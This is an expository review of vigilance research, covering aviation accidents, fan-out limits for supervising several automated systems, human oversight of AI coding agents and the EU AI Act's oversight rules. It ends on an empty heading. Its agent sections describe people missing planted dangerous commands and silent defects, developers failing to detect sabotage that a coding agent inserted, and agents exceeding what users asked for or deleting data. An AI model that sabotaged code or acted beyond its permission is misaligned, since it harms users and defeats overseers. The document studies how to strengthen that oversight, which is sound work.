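In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were preparing to land at Miami when a landing gear position light failed to come on because its bulb had burned out. While they worked on the problem, the autopilot stopped holding the aircraft's altitude. Nobody noticed the slow descent in time, and the aircraft crashed into the Everglades. Airlines responded by creating the role of pilot monitoring and the altitude callouts that Casner and Schooler later studied.

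In February 1985, one of the four engines on China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, lost power high over the Pacific, and the aircraft began to slow and pull to one side. The autopilot compensated for the pull, so the aircraft stayed roughly level while the crew concentrated on the engine. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. Everyone survived. American investigators blamed the crew's preoccupation with the engine and their failure to monitor the instruments, and listed overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

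The instruments kept displaying the information both crews needed, but the crews had to look at them to notice it. In each case, an obvious minor fault drew attention away from a less obvious major one. The autopilot on Flight 006 also compensated for so long that it was hard to see it was having difficulty controlling the aircraft.

Accidents like these show that skilled people with every reason to pay attention can miss a serious problem, but not how often this happens. In 1994 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and K. J. Korte examined reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA database of incidents that pilots, controllers and others report voluntarily. Of the reports in which they suspected overreliance on automation, 77 percent involved a probable vigilance failure.

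The 77 percent figure covers only reports that already looked like overreliance on automation. Since overreliance largely consists of not checking the automation, a high percentage is almost guaranteed. The figure does not show how many failures crews miss or what share of all incidents inattention causes. Analysts also have to infer a lapse of attention afterwards. Aich and colleagues point out that such a lapse leaves no trace in the logs, which record what happened to the aircraft but not where anyone was looking.

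Even a perfect reading of every report would not yield a rate of missed failures, because nobody knows how many failures occurred without a report. In this invented example, two fleets each have 10,000 automation failures in a year:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that crews missed | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of misses that crews reported | 50% | 5% |
| Reports of missed failures | 50 | 50 |
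| Failures that crews caught | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| Share of catches that crews reported | 1% | 1.1% |
| Reports of caught failures | 99 | 99 |

Two fleets could send in identical sets of reports, with a third of each set concerning missed failures, even if crews missed 1 percent of failures in fleet A and 10 percent in fleet B. Crews cannot report a failure that they never discover, and they have little reason to report one that they corrected at once. Reports are therefore much more useful for learning how crews miss failures than for measuring how often they do. For example, reports can show how an autopilot hides an engine's loss of power.

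### Expertise, colleagues, alarms and breaks

Expertise helps people recognise a problem and respond to it, but it seems to offer less protection against failing to look. The 747 pilots missed a quarter of their callouts, and experienced lifeguards still showed a decline. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge other research in which experienced operators used their knowledge of the situation to compensate for part of the loss. Casner and Schooler did not test novices, so their experiment does not measure how much the pilots' experience helped.

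A second person should help a great deal if the two people's lapses are independent. If each misses 25 percent of callouts, both would miss the same one only about 6 percent of the time. But crews' lapses are often not independent, because the same problem can occupy everybody, as it did on Flight 401. Colleagues may also rely on one another to watch. In 2013 an Asiana Airlines crew let their speed fall too low on the approach to San Francisco and crashed, although the airspeed was in plain view. According to the accident investigators, three pilots were in the cockpit, one more than usual, and a fourth was in the passenger cabin. Casner and Schooler put all four in the cockpit.

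Because Casner and Schooler told the second pilot in their simulator not to volunteer help, they could not measure what a normal crew would have caught. Sharpe and colleagues consider it an open question whether teams can make up for their members' limits. Coworkers also interrupt each other, and pilots missed some callouts while talking.

With an alarm, people don't have to keep looking for the faults its designers foresaw, but they do have to notice the alarm when they are busy. On Flight 401, a chime sounded for about half a second when the aircraft had dropped 250 feet below its set altitude. The crew were concentrating on the landing gear, and nobody reacted. The chime was brief even though the altitude error persisted, and an alarm that continued until somebody acknowledged it would have been harder to miss. One experiment in Aich and colleagues' review deals only with how controllers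 fail to detect warnings.

Laboratory tests provide good evidence for breaks, but at work it matters whether someone else keeps watching. Coastal Command's radar operators handed the screen to somebody else, whereas a pilot who answers the radio gets a break from watching the altimeter but may leave nobody watching it. Handovers also have a drawback, because the new person has to find out what the system has been doing.

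Sharpe and colleagues report that vigilance research has still not led to an agreed limit on continuous monitoring. To set one, researchers would need to know how often pilots or controllers miss real events in the first hour of a shift and in the sixth, and none of the studies above measured this. Researchers could start with altitude callouts. Flight data show when each callout was due, and a cockpit recording would show whether the pilot made it, so researchers could calculate a miss rate over whole flights without waiting for anything to fail.

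## One person supervising several automated systems

Two pilots share one aircraft. With more capable automation, an employer can reverse the ratio and have one person supervise several systems, such as uncrewed aircraft or AI programs that write software. Each system runs by itself most of the time, so one person can attend to them in turn, within limits.

### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers call the number of systems that one person can operate the fan-out. It depends on two times. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is roughly how long it can work acceptably without attention. The interaction time is how long the operator then needs to set it going again. In its usual form, the estimate is:

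fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose each robot works for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help. The fan-out is 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11. After helping the first robot, the operator has ten minutes before it needs help again, which is enough to help ten others for a minute each.

Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that longer neglect times and shorter interaction times both raise the fan-out. In this example, it would rise to 21 if either the robots could work unattended for 20 minutes or the interface cut each interaction to 30 seconds.

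The estimate assumes that the robots need help one after another, but real requests overlap. The table uses the same averages, ten minutes of work and one minute of help, but both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions.

| Robots | Robots working at any moment, on average | Average wait before the operator turns to a robot | Time the operator is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.2 | 38 seconds | 52% |
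| 11 | 8.4 | 2 minutes 9 seconds | 84% |
| 16 | 9.8 | 5 minutes 22 seconds | 98% |

With perfect timing, ten of the 11 robots would be working at any moment, but with random timing only 8.4 are, on average. Adding five robots puts just 1.4 more to work, because most of the extra ones wait in a queue. A five-minute wait is acceptable for a robot that has stopped safely, but perhaps not for an aircraft low on fuel.

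The estimate also leaves out the time an operator needs to remember what a robot was doing and work out what has happened since. If that takes another minute, each interaction lasts two minutes and the fan-out falls from 11 to 6.

More seriously, the fan-out calculation omits robots that go wrong without requesting help. At a fan-out of 11, the operator has no time to look for such failures. If the operator also spends half a minute checking each robot in every 11-minute cycle, each robot takes a minute and a half, and the operator has time for only seven. Even then, a check helps only if the operator recognises the fault, as in the earlier scanning calculation.

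Crandall and Cummings (2007) also explicitly assume that the robots do independent tasks. If two of them can get in each other's way, the operator also has to keep track of how their work fits together.

### Four hours with little to do

An operator can supervise far fewer systems than the fan-out allows and still monitor them badly. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2012), people supervised several simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours. Software scheduled the vehicles' work, sometimes imperfectly, and needed the operator's input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, or about 24, 12 or 8 times per session. If each input took a minute, the operator would have been busy 3 to 10 percent of the time.

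People generally responded faster to system-generated events as the four hours went on, perhaps because of practice, but they became less able to keep their attention on the task. Neither measure shows how many faults they would have missed if the system had not flagged them.

In *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, a thesis that Cummings supervised, Hart studied how operators cope with such long, quiet missions. Operators with low vigilance performed worse than those with high vigilance. But distraction did not always hurt performance, and the second-best performer seems to have alternated between attending to the vehicles and being distracted. This works well if the operator's attention returns when the system needs it, but it is riskier when a failure is brief and gives no warning.

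The same laboratory then tried to bring operators' attention back with alerts. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), each participant worked two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted much of the time, but possibly unsuitable for those who could sustain attention by themselves. A designer would therefore want to know how well an operator sustains attention before turning the alerts on.

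These experiments lasted much longer than most vigilance tests, and the wait between inputs was closer to the wait in real supervisory work. But several inputs an hour is still far more than a very reliable system would need.

### Answering, reviewing and watching

Software developers now supervise several AI agents at once. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands until a new feature works. Supervising one can mean answering its requests, reviewing its finished work or watching it as it works.

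Vigilance research applies most directly to watching the systems, because the supervisor has to notice a problem without being told when to look. When a system requests input, it alerts the supervisor, and the request usually stays on the screen until someone answers. Someone reviewing a system's work knows there is something to inspect and can take as long as they like. People can still answer requests or review work carelessly, but a vigilance decrement is only one possible reason.

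### Permission requests

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes.

The 97 percent approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands. An experimenter has to know which commands are dangerous to find out what people miss.

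Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent).

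The dangerous command stayed on the screen in the middle of the testers' work, and they had to respond to it before continuing. Looking at another display therefore cannot explain why any of them missed it, though many may have clicked without reading.

About 17 percent of testers refused the dangerous command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Each tester met only one such command, so the comparison is between different people. The drop could be a vigilance decrement, but testers who got through that many requests may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. If they did so 3 percent of the time, as ordinary users do, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, which is poor. Without the real figure, we cannot distinguish low sensitivity from a reluctance to refuse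 anything.

The results also suggest how well a person would back up the automated check. The testers refused only 6 (5 percent) of the 116 commands that the check missed. Those 116 may have been the hardest to recognise, though, and the testers did not know they were acting as a backup.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. A developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. But ordinary users see dangerous commands much less often than once per session.

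People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on agents that exceed what the user asked for. Participants who decided on such actions as they came up approved 96 of 238, or 40 percent. Each participant saw seven of these actions, so they were not rare, and in other tasks people miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the better result to frequency alone.

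Another group in the experiment first wrote rules about what the agent could do. They approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions that their rules left for them to review. The higher rate does not show that writing rules made people careless, because the rules had already handled other actions and those that remained may have been more tempting to approve.

Reading an approval request carefully is sometimes not enough to show what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the script contains. Like the aviation incident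 reports, these reports show how approval can fail but cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

### Experienced users

Users may repeatedly approve an agent's requests because they trust it, but interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that they can also do so out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. Many users stop answering requests altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

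An earlier Anthropic study, published in February 2026, compared new and experienced users. As Blockchain News reports it, new users let the agent proceed without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

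Experienced users' more frequent interruptions may not mean that they watch more closely. Someone who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing it, whereas someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt, so the difference could just reflect how each group stops bad steps. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so part of the change may be people adjusting the settings to suit themselves. Without knowing how many turns went wrong, we also cannot tell what share of the errors either group stopped.

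### Running several coding agents

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three at once. The most anyone had run in ordinary use was eight, though one person had handed small jobs to 20 agents online.

Developers absorbed in one window often did not notice that an agent in another had hit an error or was waiting for an answer until they switched to it. This is the queue in the fan-out table, but the wait is longer because the operator does not know that an agent needs attention. Returning to a window also took effort, and one developer could not remember what they had told the first agent to do.

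The researchers then built a tool that planned the work and displayed the state of every agent on a dashboard. Sixteen developers each worked for 20 minutes with the tool and 20 minutes without it, and had six small programming jobs to finish each time.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
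| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

*The last two differences were not statistically significant.*

The tool helped people keep up with requests, and they ran about one more agent at a time. It did not clearly help them correct an agent that was doing the wrong thing. Some participants thought they understood the work less well because they no longer had to reconstruct what each agent had done. One reported being less likely to inspect the work deeply.

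Participants did not have to review any code, and the researchers checked only that the reported changes existed. The experiment therefore measured how many agents people could keep busy, not how many errors they caught. An employer who used these results to decide how many agents a developer should run would know little about how well the developer supervised them.

### Errors in finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the errors people miss when several agents are running. Twelve employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent to run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

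Of the 31 attempts that ran to completion, 16 ended in a wrong result: one of nine for the pizza, five of ten for the recipes and ten of 12 for the aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Nobody did the tasks one at a time, so we don't know whether running three agents at once made people miss more errors.

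In a later experiment, 12 other employees judged answers that the agent had already produced, half of them wrong. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. The employees judged 73 percent of the answers correctly with the old display and 77 percent with the new one. We can infer from the detailed figures that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one.

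Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined where reviews fail. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with one coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a silent defect. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

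Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 percent. One such defect, in a billing task, was code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

| How far the review went | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant did more than run the required check | 65 |
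| Tested something that the task's requirements put at risk | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

*Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.*

Most failures occurred before participants had seen any evidence of the defect. Participants were active, but many ran tests that could not have revealed it. Five others had the evidence but did not understand it. Confidence was not a reliable sign of success, since participants rated theirs 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place.

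Time on the task was a better sign of whether people fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 minutes when they did not, though finding and repairing a defect itself takes time. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure by the agent seemed to make reviewers more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect needs a larger test.

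These studies used small samples and tasks that took minutes. Because they planted errors or chose tasks that agents got wrong, participants saw errors much more often than a developer using a good agent would. The hit rates could therefore be too high or too low for everyday use. Long and colleagues cite a larger experiment in which 94 percent of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even among those who saw an explicit warning, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

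### Watching agents as they work

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing results cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people must assess agents' actions as they happen. Review also comes too late for some errors, such as deleting a database that cannot be restored.

Nobody can read everything that agents produce. Long and colleagues cite estimates that a coding agent writes 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a person reading with concentration can read 20 to 40. At those rates, a person could read 10 to 29 percent of one agent's code as it is being written, or 3 to 10 percent of the code from three agents. A person watching several agents therefore has to sample their output, as with a large panel of dials, except that an agent's past output remains available to read later.

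In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 73 users of AI agents rated more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice. These ratings are opinions, not detection rates, and users cannot rate failures they never discovered. One common but little-studied problem was an agent that keeps running without getting anywhere. It looks busy and makes no requests, so the supervisor has to notice the lack of progress.

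None of these studies measured how many errors people catch while watching several agents, or whether they catch fewer after an hour or a day. The experiments with uncrewed vehicles lasted long enough, but a simulated vehicle that needs a new schedule is too different from an agent writing code for researchers to estimate these numbers from the results. To measure them, researchers would have to plant errors at known times in several agents' work, have people watch for hours, and record both the errors they catch and their unnecessary interruptions.

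### What Article 14 requires

European law will nevertheless rely on people to notice when some AI systems go wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. The article specifically requires that they be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

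Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, but it does not set a detection rate, a maximum length of watch or a limit on how many systems one person may oversee. A provider could supply a good display and a stop button without knowing how often an overseer would notice a failure in time to use them.

The requirements do not apply yet. An amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Writing ordinary software does not by itself make an agent high-risk, so Article 14 would usually not cover the developers in these studies.

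## Whether laboratory results carry over, and what a representative test needs

A company that has to provide human oversight might use published experiments to estimate how often its overseers would notice a failure in time. Psychologists have disagreed since 1960 about whether those experiments can be used this way. The company could instead test overseers doing the job itself, but this is more difficult than it seems.

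### The dispute over relevance

E. Elliott, one of the first critics, doubted that the rapid early decline in Mackworth's clock test occurred in realistic work. According to Thackray and colleagues, he argued that the decline had never appeared in studies that closely simulated searches by radar or asdic (an early name for sonar). Detection sometimes declined slowly over a two-hour watch, but more often it did not decline at all.

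This argument assumes that a close simulation preserves whatever keeps people attentive at sea. It also conflicts with Coastal Command's records, in which real radar operators became less efficient within an hour. Peter Colquhoun later found declines among people monitoring sonar signals, and in 1995 Ross Pigeau and colleagues found one among people watching for aircraft entering a designated airspace. The early drop therefore occurs outside the clock test too, though Elliott was right that it is not inevitable.

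Critics such as A. W. Kibler, who wrote about aerospace monitoring in 1965, pointed out that work with newer systems involved clearer and longer signals, more sources and harder decisions than the clock test. According to *A Comparison of the Vigilance Performance of Men and Women*, a 1978 report from the same laboratory as Thackray's, Kibler concluded that nobody should apply results from simple tests to such work without first checking that they carry over. His argument shows that a check is necessary but leaves open whether the results carry over. In 1966, Howell and his colleagues found a large decline in performance on the kind of crowded display Kibler had in mind.

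Much of the case against applying simple tests to complex work rests on Adams's laboratory experiments, which used a task that looks more like the job than simple tests do. Critics who cite these experiments are therefore also generalising from the laboratory.

In 1967, Alphonse Chapanis advised extreme caution in applying the results of any laboratory research to practical problems. He argued that an experiment varies only a few of the things that affect behaviour at work, and that one it leaves out could cancel or even reverse the result. Factors also change when an experimenter brings them into the laboratory. Strict control makes very small effects detectable, including some too small to matter. Experimenters tend to measure whatever is convenient, and they often present signals in artificial ways.

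Research on noise illustrates his point about omitted factors. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that loud continuous noise does little harm to the performance of people monitoring a single source, but it makes people monitoring several displays slower and less accurate. A manager who relied on the single-source experiments would wrongly conclude that noise doesn't matter in a control room.

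Most of Chapanis's objections also apply to research in workplaces. A study at one power station does not cover conditions that differ at another, and the researchers may be limited to measuring what the station already records. Douglas Mook offered another reply in "In defense of external invalidity" (1983). He argued that many experiments test a theory's prediction about what will happen under particular conditions, so they need to create those conditions but do not need to resemble daily life. This is a good defence of using the clock test to study attention, but not of using it to predict how many faults a night shift will miss.

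In 1977, Friedhelm Nachreiner reported experiments on the validity of vigilance experiments. In 1984, Robert Mackie wrote about the relevance of research, and in 1987 he asked in *Human Factors* whether vigilance researchers were ready to offer countermeasures. In the same issue, Earl Wiener asked how far anyone had applied the research, and Adams replied to its critics.

Wiener's question is still fair. In *The Watching*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, Gawron (2019) lists six ways to reduce the decrement and considers four difficult to introduce at work: telling operators what they missed, increasing their motivation, giving them an accurate estimate of the signal rate, and regularly showing them sample signals. But airport screeners get both feedback and sample signals from their test images, so some of these remedies are practical where an employer can create realistic test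 signals.

### Can a classification of tasks bridge the gap?

Some researchers hoped to connect laboratory tasks to jobs by classifying both. *Vigilance*, a 1987 chapter subtitled "Taxonomy and Utility", describes a classification that takes account of how tasks relate to one another, how demanding they are, and whether sensitivity or the response criterion changes during the watch. A designer could use such a scheme to classify a monitoring job and look up the results of similar experiments.

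In *Some Generalizations about Generalization* (1988), Chapanis called it a fallacy that classifying tasks makes research more widely applicable. He also thought it wrong to assume that basic research generalises better than applied research, or that designers can use general findings immediately. He argued that a study meant to predict behaviour in a particular job should resemble that job as closely as possible.

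Parasuraman's memory rule has a mixed record. It drew attention to a feature of tasks that clearly matters, but researchers soon found many exceptions. A classification of tasks can help a designer decide which experiments to read, but the designer cannot use it to work out the miss rate for the plant.

### Hancock's argument about imposed watching

The critics above mostly accepted that the vigilance decrement was real and asked where else it occurred. In *In Search of Vigilance*, Hancock (2013) asked how far laboratories create the phenomena psychologists study there.

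In a vigilance experiment, the experimenter decides what the participant must watch and which events matter, and the participant must keep watching. Hancock thinks this enforced monitoring causes the decline in detections, and he compares the decline to an iatrogenic disease, one caused by medical treatment. Psychologists usually describe the decline as a loss of capacity, but he thinks it would be more useful to say that "invigilance" increases than that vigilance runs down. He holds the people who design such tasks responsible.

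If enforced watching causes the decrement, workplaces that enforce it should produce the decrement too, so managers cannot dismiss it as a laboratory artefact. Employers, like experimenters, decide what people must watch and for how long. Coastal Command's operators did not choose to watch a radar screen for an hour, and a plant operator cannot leave when the panel becomes dull. Hancock himself concludes in *On The Nature Of Vigilance* (2017) that vigilance is becoming more important as automation spreads.

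His argument matters more for the choice of remedy. People need rest if they lose a capacity, but if the imposed duty is the problem, a designer should change the job so that people have their own reason to look.

An experimenter could test this by pairing participants. One member of each pair would decide when to inspect a display, and the other would have to inspect it at the same moments. Both would see the same signals at the same rate, so a steeper decline in the second person's performance would support Hancock. If both declined equally, the lack of choice would not be the cause, at least in that task.

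### Size, direction and mechanism

Saying that vigilance results "carry over" may mean one of three things. One is that the effect is the same size at work, so that a 10 percent fall in detections in the laboratory predicts a 10 percent fall in the control room. A weaker claim is that the direction is the same, so that performance at work also gets worse with time. The third is that the same mechanism operates in both places, such as people looking less often, whatever its effect on performance.

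A simple test can identify the right mechanism but give the wrong size and direction for its effect in a complex system. Suppose people look at a display every 10 seconds early in a watch and every 30 seconds later, and recognise any signal they look at.

| What the person has to notice | Early in the watch | Later in the watch |
|---|---|---|
| A signal that lasts 1 second | 10% detected | 3% detected |
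| A signal that lasts 20 seconds | 100% detected | 67% detected |
| A fault that stays until someone notices it | Noticed after 5 s on average | Noticed after 15 s on average |
| The same fault, if the person must also diagnose it and gets quicker with practice (from 30 s to 15 s) | Diagnosed after 35 s on average | Diagnosed after 30 s on average |

The mechanism is the same in every row. Detection falls by two-thirds for the briefest signal and by one-third for the 20-second signal. In the third row nobody misses a signal, and in the last row performance improves because faster diagnosis more than offsets the less frequent looks. An experimenter who used only the one-second signal would have found a real change in behaviour, but could not have predicted any of the other results without knowing how long the signals lasted and what else the task required.

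Similar declines in the laboratory and the plant can also mislead, because they may have different causes. If detections fall by 15 percent in both, the laboratory participants may have adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, and the plant operators may have been busy on the telephone. A remedy that worked in the laboratory would then fail in the plant.

Each claim therefore needs its own kind of evidence. A claim about size requires measuring performance in conditions close to the job. A claim about direction is stronger if the same trend appears in many different tasks. To test a claim about mechanism, researchers should change the supposed cause both in the laboratory and on the job. If operators miss faults because they look too rarely, for example, reminders to look should reduce misses in both settings.

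Even between laboratories, the evidence on how much detection slows during a watch is poor. Thackray and colleagues collected average detection times from four experiments with 4 to 8 symbols on the screen. The times ranged from 2.4 to 4.9 seconds, fairly close agreement for different equipment and signals. But the increase during a watch varied far more. On crowded screens it was about one second in Adams's experiments and 14 seconds in Howell's most difficult condition. A designer could reasonably guess how quickly people will notice an obvious change on a small display, but not how much slower they will become.

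The direction of the effect is more consistent, with exceptions. H. J. Jerison found that the decline was much steeper when people monitored three displays, and that it began with the first signal. In other experiments with many sources, the decline was slight or absent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that making a task more complex can worsen the decline or remove it, depending on how the experimenter adds the complexity.

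Kibler's warning applies most clearly to the size of the effect, since longer signals and extra duties change how much harm a lapse does. Elliott also disputed the effect's direction, and Hancock disputes the usual account of its mechanism. An experiment that answers one of these objections may not answer the others.

### Checks outside the usual laboratory

In 1989 R. F. Johnson and D. J. McMenemy had soldiers stand in a simulated foxhole for three hours and watch a realistic scene for pop-up enemy silhouettes. When soldiers saw one, they pressed a telegraph key and fired a rifle simulator. They took longer to notice the targets as time passed, and by the end they felt tired instead of vigorous. Johnson and McMenemy recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

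*Vigilance and Target Detection* treats this experiment as striking evidence that laboratory findings apply to real conditions. The experiment supports the claim about direction, because the participants were soldiers doing something they might do in war. But a sentry has one scene to search and almost nothing else to do, so the job is close to a simple vigilance task. The result is less informative about an operator who supervises automation between telephone calls.

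Reviews of research on occupations can also seem to draw more on actual work than they do. *The dangers of occupational vigilance* reports that performance deteriorates within 5 to 15 minutes in several occupations, but acknowledges that its evidence relies heavily on laboratory simulations. Agreement between those studies and the classic experiments is therefore weaker evidence that laboratory results carry over to work than it would be if the studies came from real shifts.

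Online studies change the setting but keep the same task. Thomson and colleagues ran their experiment online, and Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues repeated it in a laboratory with 130 students (*Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, 2018). Participants saw 500 words, one every 1.3 seconds, and 10 percent were signals, the names of four-legged animals. Some participants also saw decoys, the names of animals without four legs. The students handed over their watches, switched off their phones and worked in a private cubicle for about 12 minutes.

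| Measure | Change over time online | Change over time in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Signals detected | Steady decline | Decline, with a partial recovery in the group that saw decoys |
| False alarms | Fell | Fell |
| Response time | Rose | Rose |
| Response criterion | Became stricter | Became stricter |
| Sensitivity, by an index called A′ | Fell sharply | Rose |

A′ is an alternative to d′ that does not assume bell-shaped curves. Claypoole and colleagues state in their abstract that they replicated the online results using measures of this kind, but their detailed results show the opposite trend for sensitivity. When they counted only the decoys as false alarms, as Thomson had, sensitivity rose in the laboratory and also online, though the online rise was not significant.

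Detections declined in both settings, but the apparent mechanism depended on the setting and on the choice of index. The two settings were tested in separate experiments with different people, so we cannot attribute the discrepancy to the internet alone.

Researchers who run vigilance tests online cannot control noise, temperature, screen size or time of day, and they cannot tell whether a participant is lying in bed or sitting in a lecture. This is a serious problem for measuring how well people detect faint signals, but it may matter less for predicting behaviour at work, because a control room is not a silent cubicle either. However, a test that presents a word every 1.3 seconds is equally unlike plant supervision whether people take it online or in a laboratory.

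Researchers are still working out how to study vigilance outside the laboratory. *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026), an article in *Human Factors*, discusses the methodological problems of research in nontraditional settings and offers practical guidance. Better methods would help managers, because the figures they most need have to come from their own workplaces.

### A test for one control room

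Suppose that the manager of a chemical plant wants to know how often operators on the night shift would notice a stuck valve in time. A shift lasts 12 hours. Each operator supervises about 40 readings on several screens, keeps records, answers the telephone and works with one colleague. As in the earlier tank example, the operator has eight minutes to notice the stuck valve before it is too late to open a bypass. The valve sticks about once in every two years of continuous running, so an operator who works 2,000 hours a year would face it about once in nine years. (The plant and its figures are invented.)

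The researcher should first record what operators do on several real shifts, including when they change screens, take calls and leave their chairs. The test sessions can then copy periods drawn at random from these records. A "typical" night written by the researcher would probably leave out awkward combinations, such as a long telephone call during a delivery, when a fault is most likely to go unnoticed.

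The operator's colleague is also part of the job that a test has to represent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that some experiments found better detection by pairs and teams than by one person, some found no benefit, and at least one found worse detection. In one experiment, a second person's presence helped only when that person could see how well the participant was doing. An actor who plays the colleague and takes notes might therefore make the operator more vigilant than a real colleague would.

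### The failure and the false alarms

The simulated tank should empty at the same speed as a real one. A researcher could fit in more failures by making each one last only ten seconds, but the test would then measure whether operators check every ten seconds, which the job does not require.

Operators also need opportunities to raise false alarms. Suppose the real tank level dips harmlessly about once an hour, when a pump switches over, and then recovers. If the simulation includes these dips at the same rate, the researcher can count how often operators open the bypass without cause. Each dip counts as one event, which solves the problem of dividing a continuous watch into events, at least for moments when something looks wrong. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) likewise recommends designing vigilance tasks so that researchers can apply signal detection theory.

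The failure rate is the hardest thing to reproduce. A four-hour session with one failure and four harmless dips makes failures thousands of times more common than they are in the plant. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate how much this should change an operator's criterion. In the form that Gawron gives, the best criterion is:

β = [P(no failure) ÷ P(failure)] × [(V(correct silence) + C(false alarm)) ÷ (V(hit) + C(miss))]

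P is a probability, V the value of a good outcome and C the cost of a bad one. The operator should act only when a reading is at least β times as likely during a failure as during a harmless dip.

In two years the plant has about 17,520 harmless dips and one failure. If the stakes in a failure (the value of a hit plus the cost of a miss) are 5,000 times those in a harmless dip, β is 17,520 ÷ 5,000, or about 3.5. In the test session β is 4 ÷ 5,000, or 0.0008, so a sensible operator would open the bypass at the slightest suspicion. To bring β back to 3.5, the researcher would have to make the stakes in a failure only about 1.1 times those in a harmless dip, so operators would have to treat an empty tank as hardly worse than an unnecessary bypass.

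This adjustment would also correct only the criterion. Operators who had found a failure in every session would still have more reason to keep looking than they do in the plant. A better test would keep the stakes realistic, give each operator a single failure before any others, and include some sessions with no failure.

### Length, practice and participants

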